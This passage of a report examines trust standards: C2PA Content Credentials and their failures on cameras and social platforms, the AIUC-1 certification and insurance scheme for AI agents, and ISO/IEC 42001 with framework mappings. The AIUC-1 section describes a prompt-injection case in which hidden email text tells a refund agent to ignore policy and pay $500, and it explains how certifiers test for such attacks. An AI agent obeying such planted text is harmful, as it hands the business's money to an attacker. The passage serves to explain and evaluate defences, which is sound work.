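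A Nikon camera had accepted an outside file as its own photograph and signed it. The signature was genuine and the hash matched the picture, so nobody had broken the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. This was the right response, though honest photographers also lost the credentials on pictures taken since the launch.

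It also didn't fully work. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools could detect a cancelled certificate but didn't look for one by default, so they still accepted the pug image. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and asked the developers of one tool to change its default.

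C2PA's trust list uses the same method as browsers' lists, but no one has a browser maker's power to enforce it. When Google removes a certificate authority, it can change Chrome on users' computers. Nikon could revoke its certificates, but it had no control over the software that viewers used to check them.

Nikon's cameras used an older version of the standard, so the flaw is poor evidence about the conformance programme. But a year later, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image whose credentials identified it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which had the programme's top security rating.

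In September, Apple (2026) introduced its own system, an optional camera mode called Reference Image. The iPhone 18 Pro signs the data from its sensor, and Apple's servers turn that data into a finished picture signed by Apple. Apple argues that C2PA's approach attaches the record too late, and that viewers can't detect a failure in the chain of edits.

Apple's design covers a narrower, more easily defended claim, that a real iPhone sensor captured a particular picture within a certain period. But developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that somebody could still photograph a screen and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

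### Whether platforms keep and show credentials

Most people would see a credential on social media, if they saw one at all. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the file's credentials identified it as AI-generated, then posted it with the default settings.

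All eight platforms deleted the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open. The notice labeled the video "altered or synthetic" and did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, were on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

The news site Indicator published a larger audit the same month, covering 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only what users had made inside its app. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

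Five months later, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

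Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. These figures probably overstate the platforms' performance, because Indicator used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything, while someone trying to deceive people would pick a tool that leaves no marks.

A label appears only if several steps succeed:

share labelled = share marked × share of marks that survive × share the platform reads × share it displays

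If each step works 90% of the time, the platform labels about 66% of AI content, close to what LinkedIn and Pinterest achieved. So a platform with a low score isn't necessarily ignoring the standard, since the company that made the image may be at fault.

Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai tool, although Meta sits on the consortium's steering committee. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta marks these images with different metadata, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

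LinkedIn displays a small "cr" icon on pictures with valid credentials, and users can click it to see who signed them. But the copy that LinkedIn shows no longer contains the credentials, so users can't check the picture themselves and have to trust LinkedIn.

Much of this looks like what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The companies helped to write the standard and publicly adopted it, but often did not apply it in their own products. Unlabelled fakes still reach large audiences. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) cites a TikTok video in which a voice resembling Donald Trump's berated his Cabinet. The video had no AI label, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, counted more than 3 million views within days.

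### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels may not help even when platforms show them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts to 595 people in Britain and the United States. Seeing a picture's history often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially composites, but incomplete or invalid records also led some to disbelieve honest ones. Participants tended to confuse the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

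That confusion matters because records on real platforms are often incomplete. A news photograph may lose its record through careless handling, and a viewer may then conclude that the newspaper faked it.

Other studies are more encouraging. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake, according to The Washington Post. IPTC cites a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway that, according to its title, found that C2PA labels increase trust in digital news platforms.

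More trust helps publishers, but a label that raised trust in everything it appeared on would also help a forger who managed to get one. It would be more useful to measure whether people get better at telling real pictures from fakes, and ideally whether fewer are fooled in ordinary use. There doesn't seem to be a field study of that comparable to the Chrome experiment on EV certificates.

Users could easily ignore Content Credentials, as they ignored EV. IPTC says people see them only if the website shows them or they have installed a browser extension, and C2PA concedes that most of the public won't recognise its icon.

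The standard may be more useful to specialists. A newsroom or court deciding whether to believe a disputed video has the time and a good reason to examine its record. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy filming about fifteen years ago, partly because people dismissed real footage from Syria as false.

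### Privacy objections and the coalition's answers

A detailed record can also endanger the person who made it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that credentials can include a photo's exact location and details about the photographer's identity, in a form that any compatible system can collect. The report quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, which acknowledges that governments might misuse the system and that people could lose control over personal information.

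C2PA's main answer is that creators choose whether to take part and that tools can redact sensitive details. It has also moved personal identity out of the core standard, so a record can identify the software without naming its user.

These answers are reasonable in theory but work less well in practice. The World Privacy Forum notes that some information can't be redacted, that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases, and that companies may build products that ignore the guidance. IPTC, which supports the standard, agrees that many tools don't yet handle redaction well.

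People may also have little choice about participating. The technology writer Mike Masnick describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use software that supports C2PA. The software asked for her name and email address when she installed it. If she later films corporate wrongdoing and wants to send the footage to journalists anonymously, its metadata might identify her. Removing the credentials may make people trust her less, given the World Privacy Forum's point about missing credentials.

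IPTC recommends that publishers delete every existing record before publication and attach a new one with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This protects the source, but it also removes the records that trace the image back to the camera, so readers have to trust the publisher, as they did before the standard existed. This may be unavoidable, because a photograph's complete public history will often help identify the photographer.

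The World Privacy Forum did not review the conformance programme, which opened as the Forum was finishing its research. Checking products more carefully could reduce accidental leaks, but the programme's published aims concern security and compatibility more than whether anyone should collect the information. C2PA says it has never commissioned an independent review of its specifications, though it knows of two public reviews, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by a group of Western intelligence agencies.

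### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, audio, video and text. The marks must be effective, compatible with other systems, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, although an amendment allowed some extra months for systems already on the market.

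The act doesn't name C2PA, but a code of practice that helps companies comply recommends a watermark alongside C2PA metadata, according to IPTC. This favours the standard, though companies can try to meet the legal test in another way. The rules also apply beyond pictures. Masnick writes that they led Anthropic to watermark its AI's text, and he worries that a label showing only that AI was used doesn't distinguish people who used it to correct their English from people who used it to deceive.

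California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, for generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The makers of these systems must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting that output. Ten days later, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

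An amendment signed in October 2025 extends the law to large online platforms from 1 January 2027. They will have to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and let users inspect what they find. They must not knowingly strip such data if keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to let users include a disclosure in what they capture.

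California's law doesn't name C2PA either, but few other specifications fit that description as well. If platforms comply, they will do what the consortium could not get its own members to do. LinkedIn, for example, will probably have to stop showing an icon for credentials it has removed from the image.

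## AIUC-1, a startup's standard for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, belongs to a single startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), unlike the standard for Content Credentials, which a consortium of large companies writes. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as answering a complaint and issuing a refund, with little human supervision. AIUC writes the rules, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance against the damage a certified agent might do. Its founders argue that selling this insurance gives them a reason to be strict, which TRUSTe never had.

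### What the standard requires

In July 2026, AIUC sent the current text of AIUC-1 with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators. The text contains 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Test whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
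| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from misusing its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each type of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. Some entire requirements are optional, including those for sending risky outputs to a human reviewer and for letting users pause or stop the agent. A company could therefore get a certificate for an agent that users can't stop in the middle of a task. The company would still have to restrict which tools the agent can use and plan how its staff would respond to a failure.

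Much of AIUC-1 resembles a management-system standard, because it concerns policies, records and named managers. But six of the 51 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent itself at least every three months. These tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, invented facts, misuse of tools and any other risks the company has identified.

The two society requirements are much less demanding. The main evidence for both is test results from the developer of the underlying AI model, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can largely rely on that developer's documents. That reliance is understandable, because a small software company can't test whether a model can explain how to make a bioweapon, but AIUC's certificate then adds little to those documents. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent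 Certification*, advises buyers to ask what testing took place in the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

A certificate lasts a year. AIUC retests the agent and revises the standard every quarter. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Aguardic, another vendor, counted seven data requirements and nine security requirements in the March version. The July text has one more of each. Its last data requirement covers leaked passwords and its last security requirement covers insecure code, both risks with agents that write software.

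AIUC is reacting to new risks much faster than the payment card industry, which gave companies three years to meet the last new rules in version 4 of its standard. The drawback is that two AIUC-1 certificates issued six months apart may not mean the same thing.

### Prompt injection, from the rule to the certificate

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. An attacker sends an email and, in hidden text, tells the agent to ignore the shop's policy and pay out $500. This attack, known as prompt injection, works if the agent treats the text as an instruction.

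Under requirement B001, the company must run a testing programme to "validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". Under its more specific controls, the company should list the kinds of attack it faces, test for them at least quarterly and keep the records secure. It should also make someone responsible for fixing each weakness by a deadline that reflects its severity. For the list of attacks, AIUC suggests a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, but B001 cites the 2023 edition even though NIST published a new one in 2025.

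Other requirements are meant to limit the damage if an attack gets through. For example, the shop should watch for suspicious inputs and cap the transactions its agent can make on its own.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by an audit firm, describes what happens next. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help the company close them. AIUC then tests the agent by attacking it. In the refund example, testers might plant instructions in emails to see whether the agent pays. An auditor such as Schellman then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

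Mindgard reports that AIUC's test library contains more than 5,000 scenarios, though many are variants of the same attack. An agent doesn't necessarily face all of them. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced that its certified agent had undergone more than 900 tests, which covered several risks besides prompt injection.

What counts as a pass is less clear, because the July text doesn't set a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. AIUC gave the FSB a hypothetical example, also about unauthorised refunds, in which the final report states the acceptance criteria, what the testers found and how the agent performed after fixes. The bank using the agent then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That works for a bank that reads the report, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many attacks succeeded.

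A perfect score on 300 tests can't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate, because an agent that falls for 1% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of resisting 300 independent attacks in a row (0.99^300). An attacker who tried 100 times against such an agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failed attempts. Human testers can imitate this, and Mindgard reports that human testing normally supplements the automated tests.

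The agent can also change after a test. AIUC told the FSB that banks should reassess an agent when its underlying model, instructions, tools or permissions change. AIUC-1 requires companies to test and approve important changes themselves, but AIUC's own next test could be almost three months away. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens if a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Browser makers, by contrast, announce the date they will stop trusting a certificate authority.

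### How AIUC-1 gained acceptance

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its co-founder Rune Kvist, previously Anthropic's first product hire, told Fortune (2025) that agents passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. He also compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2. Unlike SOC 2, which customers already demanded, AIUC-1 was little known, so the company needed the support of organisations that buyers trusted.

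Mindgard says companies including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase contributed technical advice on AIUC-1, along with more than 100 corporate security chiefs. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, puts the number of security leaders at more than 250 and also lists the research organisation MITRE, a Stanford laboratory and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, as contributors.

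People can easily confuse advising on a standard with being certified against it. Mindgard lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies "signing up early", but the only role it describes for either is helping to develop the standard.

The voice AI company ElevenLabs is a technical contributor to AIUC-1, holds a certificate and bought AIUC's first insurance policy. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses caused by hallucinations (false statements by the agent), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Traditional insurers back the policy.

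AIUC also recruited established auditors. Schellman (2026) became the first in February, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, now offers the audit too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full accreditation in November. AIUC grants this accreditation itself, whereas certifiers for ISO's standards can get theirs from a separate body such as UKAS.

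The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry. In July 2026, Drata, one of the large compliance-automation vendors, added AIUC-1 to its software (*New Framework Support*, 2026).

The most valuable endorsement probably came in October 2026 from the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2, so AIUC-1 could spread without AIUC having to persuade each buyer separately.

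The combination could also spread the problems of SOC 2, where clients choose their auditors and some buyers never read the reports. AIUC's testing helps with the first problem because AIUC itself runs the attacks on the agent, so an accountant who signs without checking can't invent the results.

Many of AIUC's supporters could make money from the standard. Audit firms can charge for audits, the AICPA's members can sell the joint offering, and Drata can sell software. They may still believe AIUC-1 is good, and some know a lot about security. But their support is weaker evidence than the same number of endorsements from organisations that wouldn't profit from the standard.

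Public announcements and registry entries identify six certificate holders by November 2026, and there may be more. Besides ElevenLabs and KPMG, they include Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, and the finance software company BlackLine (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance's registry also lists Alpharun, a sales-coaching company (*STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, 2025), and Ada, which makes customer-service agents (*STAR Registry Listing for Ada*).

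ElevenLabs, KPMG, Fieldguide and BlackLine each advertised being the first in some category to adopt AIUC-1. Fieldguide, for example, was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to do so. Being first is useful for marketing, but it won't attract later adopters. AIUC-1 appears to be in the first of Bernstein and Cashore's three phases, when the firms that join are mostly those that find it easy to comply. It hasn't yet had to choose between staying strict and bringing in the rest of the industry.

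### Earlier AI certificates

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, certified AI systems before AIUC did. It began developing an ethics certification in 2018 and later named it CertifAIEd. The programme assesses AI products for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the certification. The IEEE was still running the programme in 2025, when it also offered certificates to individual professionals.

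The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, worked with the World Economic Forum and others on a certificate for AI systems. It later focused more on benchmarks and on assessing how whole organisations manage AI.

Both efforts continued after their launch publicity faded, but neither seems to have become a routine requirement for selling software. Zeltser and Mindgard each compare AIUC-1 with other frameworks, and neither mentions CertifAIEd or the Responsible AI Institute. AIUC has tried to avoid the same obscurity by focusing on the security staff who can block a purchase, and by offering insurance, which didn't come with a certificate for ethical AI.

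### One company with several roles

According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman objects that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. The company writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with the issuer-paid credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

The outside auditors only partly solve this problem. Schellman emphasises that it doesn't advise the companies it audits, but AIUC helps those companies fix their gaps before it tests them. An accountant who had helped design a client's controls would have trouble signing an independent SOC 2 opinion on them. The outside auditor is more independent than AIUC, but it works mainly from documents and other evidence of controls, while AIUC runs the attacks that reveal how the agent behaves.

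The company seeking the certificate has some control too, since it chooses its auditor. Zeltser points out that it also decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The July text still lacks a definition, although AIUC proposed one to the FSB in the same submission. Schellman advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, but the published requirements don't oblige them to.

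A certificate may cover less than readers assume. KPMG's covers one product, aIQ Capture, and not the firm's other uses of AI. Zeltser recommends asking which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly results.

AIUC has been fairly candid about these limits. It told the FSB that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a bank has set up an agent properly. It also disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". These warnings are good advice for regulators, but buyers are more likely to see AIUC's badge than its submission to the FSB.

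### What a bad certificate would cost AIUC

AIUC's founders reply that they have money at stake. A rating agency didn't have to pay when a security it had rated highly collapsed, but an insurer pays when an insured agent causes a loss. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host had invested in AIUC, that this pushes an insurer towards sensible rules. Nobody will buy the insurance if the rules are too strict, and the insurer will pay too many claims if they are too lax.

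AIUC apparently doesn't pay the claims itself, so this argument is weaker for AIUC than for a company that does. Citing media reports, Mindgard describes AIUC as an underwriting agent that designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission. A licensed insurer (Beazley is named as one) issues the policy and pays the claims. Part of AIUC's commission may depend on how low the claims are.

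Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AIUC arranges 50 policies with premiums of $100,000 each, for a total of $5 million. It keeps 15% ($750,000), plus another 5% ($250,000) in years with few claims. If one agent causes a $3 million loss, the insurer pays $3 million and AIUC loses at most $250,000 in commission that year. If AIUC also earned $50,000 from certifying each of the 50 agents, its certification income would be $2.5 million, ten times the commission it could lose.

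AIUC could lose more in the long run, because an insurer that kept paying claims on badly tested agents would probably stop working with it. A startup that depends on a few insurers has good reason to fear this. But the threat works only if the insurer examines AIUC's testing or has already suffered losses.

The founders' argument also applies only to agents insured through AIUC. Mindgard explains that the insurance is a separate product, which companies may buy once they are certified. If a certified company doesn't buy it and its agent fails, AIUC keeps the certification fee and risks only its reputation, which TRUSTe also had at stake.

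Finally, an insurance policy has a maximum payout and a list of exclusions. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's report on AIUC's latest fundraising, repeats the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If that agent's policy paid at most $5 million, the insurer would have no direct reason to care whether the damage was $5 million or $200 million. In the second case, the agent's maker or the victims would bear the other $195 million. Neely suggests asking AI vendors who insures them and what the policy excludes.

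According to the podcast's introduction, private insurance may not work at all for the worst disasters, and the government is in effect the insurer of last resort. AIUC-1 has a requirement on catastrophic misuse, but AIUC's insurance gives the company little incentive to enforce it strictly.

### Fire insurance, crash tests and cyber insurance

Kvist and Dattani draw on history to argue that insurers can make a technology safer. Kvist's first example is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, which inspected houses and set conditions for insuring them. But when it stopped covering houses with trees in front, which it considered a fire hazard, other Philadelphians founded a rival in 1784 that covered them. Owners could then keep their trees and still be insured, so the first company's refusal didn't remove the hazard.

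Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, is a closer precedent. The engineer William Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were worried about electrical wiring. UL tests samples of a product and then makes unannounced factory visits to check that the manufacturer is still making the same thing. It became a lasting part of American product safety, even though manufacturers pay for the tests.

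UL had several advantages over AIUC. It didn't sell insurance, and fire insurers wanted accurate results from it because they paid for the fires. Its engineers could also overload a wire and measure how hot it got. A lamp that passes will behave much the same next year, while an AI agent may get a new model next week and then face attackers looking for its weak points.

Dattani also mentions insurers' crash tests. In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which generally buys the cars it crashes instead of having manufacturers hire it. It publishes bad ratings as well as good ones, and it has found that drivers of cars with good ratings in its frontal test were less likely to die in frontal crashes. AIUC borrowed the idea of insurers supporting tests, but the companies it tests are its customers, and they can choose which agent to submit.

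Cyber insurance is a less flattering precedent, and probably a more relevant one, because it too covers software that changes quickly and faces intelligent attackers. In 2020 the researchers Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore questioned how much it improves security. Insurers can ask about a customer's defences and require better ones, but competition discourages them from demanding too much, since the customer can switch to a less demanding insurer. The policy scholar Josephine Wolff was similarly sceptical in her 2022 book on the subject, arguing that insurers had struggled to collect good data on which defences prevent losses, and that paying ransoms for their customers could encourage more attacks.

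Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020. Many then refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. So insurance can improve security, but in this case insurers became demanding only after losing a lot of money.

The market for AI insurance may develop in the same way. Ross (2026) reports that the large insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI. That should help AIUC, because companies that lose their existing cover will need another source. But Ross also describes a rival startup, Testudo, which can quote a price within an hour based on general facts about the customer's business and the AI model it uses. A company that wants insurance quickly may prefer that to weeks of testing.

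Insurers have more power when nobody can operate without them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that oil tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. AI agents face no such general rule. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on each assessment. Developers could then no longer go uninsured, but they could still shop for a lenient insurer unless insurers expected to pay heavily for mistakes.

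### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few exist for AI agents. Dattani said that many losses are small enough for companies to absorb without telling an insurer, and that older data would describe a different generation of AI anyway. AIUC uses the results of its test attacks as a substitute.

Test results can supply only part of a price:

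expected yearly loss = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × average loss from a success

The tests help to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose it is 1%. If an agent faces 100 attacks a year and each successful one costs $1,000, the expected annual loss is $1,000. With 10,000 attacks a year and a cost of $100,000 per successful attack, it is $10 million. Insurers still need experience from real businesses to know which figure is closer. They must also consider that many agents run on the same few AI models, so one new attack could produce claims from many customers at once.

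Loss data can't yet show whether AIUC-1 works. In its submission to the FSB, AIUC doesn't cite any figures on losses or incidents among certified agents, and it asks regulators to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents, which a fair comparison would need. There are also far too few certificates. If 5% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification cut that to 2.5%, researchers would need to follow about 900 agents in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

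They would also have to account for which companies apply, since firms with good security may be more willing to let AIUC attack their agents. Certified agents would then have fewer incidents even if certification changed nothing. AIUC could provide some earlier evidence by publishing how often agents fail their first test, what their makers fix, and how the agents perform in later quarters. That would at least show whether companies are fixing real weaknesses to get the certificate.

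## ISO/IEC 42001 and compliance mappings between AI frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management-system standard for AI. An auditor can certify a company against it without running the company's models, whereas AIUC tests an AI agent by attacking it. Large AI companies hold the certificate, and many use it to support claims about their compliance with other rules. They do this with a compliance mapping, or crosswalk, which is a table that links the requirements of one framework to those of another.

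### What the auditor examines

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certification is for the management system.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, it needs an AI policy, named managers, a method for assessing risks, and an assessment of how the software could affect people. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data quality, testing and records of how the system runs. The company may leave out controls it considers irrelevant, but it must explain why in writing. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

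The company then hires a certifier. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes the sequence. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents. In Stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company follows them. The certifier issues the certificate once the company has resolved any major nonconformities (serious failures to meet the standard). Shorter audits follow in the next two years, and a full audit precedes renewal.

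For the ranking software, the auditor would check that the company had set an accuracy target, tested against it and dealt with bad results. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or decide whether the target was strict enough, so two companies could both be certified even if one's software makes three times as many mistakes as the other's.

A company that fails Stage 2 can usually fix the problems and continue, and customers don't normally learn about the failed attempt.

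### Who checks the certifiers, and who holds certificates

As with ISO 9001, national accreditors check the certifiers, and the audited company pays for the audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, these checks include a witness audit, in which the accreditor watches the certifier at work.

The rules for these certifiers are fairly new. IEC (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The American accreditor ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 and its own Rule 59 among its programme documents.

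To prevent a conflict of interest, one of the new rules bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The clause is reproduced in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditor. AIUC, by contrast, helps companies close their gaps before it tests them. A certifier that follows the rule could still be lenient to keep a client, and accreditors see only a sample of its audits.

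Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for some of their AI services. Each certificate has a stated scope, which the company proposes, so buyers have to check whether it includes the product they are buying.

No general law requires ISO/IEC 42001. Demand comes mostly from business customers, as it does for SOC 2. Microsoft, for example, includes the standard in its requirements for some suppliers of sensitive AI systems.

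### Where the EU's own standards stand

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Such a presumption would require authorities to prove that the company had broken the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. Broadly, ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of how much risk the provider is willing to accept.

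The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write new standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

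The first finished standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal force on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert records. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the requirements it covers, mainly those in Article 17 of the AI Act.

That leaves most of the Act without a standard. The Commission's request also covered risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. As of 21 October 2026, the European Parliament described all the remaining standards as still in development. The first standard is another one for how a company runs its processes, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standards on accuracy and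 robustness would address how a model behaves more directly.

The EU also postponed the law because the standards were late. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect later that month.

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
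| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own conformity, without a notified body. This makes the standards more important, because they will often be the only detailed test that anyone applies.

People outside the process have found it hard to see who is writing the European AI standards. Euronews (2025) reported figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, showing that corporate representatives made up 56% of the experts on the French national committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one. A complaint to the European Ombudsman objected that the public could not see the European committee's membership or minutes, and that big technology companies dominated it. CEN and CENELEC reply that no European work on AI standards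 has ever involved a wider range of participants, including small firms and campaign groups. Both claims can be true, because a committee open to everyone can still be full of people whose employers pay them to attend. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue with the Commission.

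Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said in the campaign group's report that standards bodies tend to focus on process and that a CE mark won't guarantee that an AI system is free of bias.

### Why companies map frameworks onto one another

A company selling AI in several countries may face the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related international standards. They conclude that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check compliance.

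Many of these documents overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, for example, both call for an organisation to assess its risks and name the people responsible for them. To avoid starting again, a company that has done this once makes a table showing which of its existing controls correspond to each new requirement. Compliance-automation vendors sell software with such tables built in.

The EU also uses mappings, in the form of an annex to each harmonised standard that links its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy. Independent consultants examine the annex, and the Commission reviews the standard before giving it legal effect. A vendor's mapping table can look similar but may have had no comparable review.

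### How NIST makes a mapping

NIST has published a method for mapping one framework to another in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). NIST designed the method for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expects it to work for other subjects. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of requirement it compares, and how complete it should be. The mapper then chooses a way to describe relationships, compares the requirements in pairs, and records the reason for each judgment.

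The simplest kind of table, which NIST calls a concept crosswalk, records only that two requirements are related. They might be equivalent, or one might be a small part of the other. The table can save readers a little time, but they still have to study both documents to find out how the requirements are related.

A more informative kind borrows five relationships from set theory. Treat each requirement as a set of demands, and suppose that a company already meets the control on the other side of the table:

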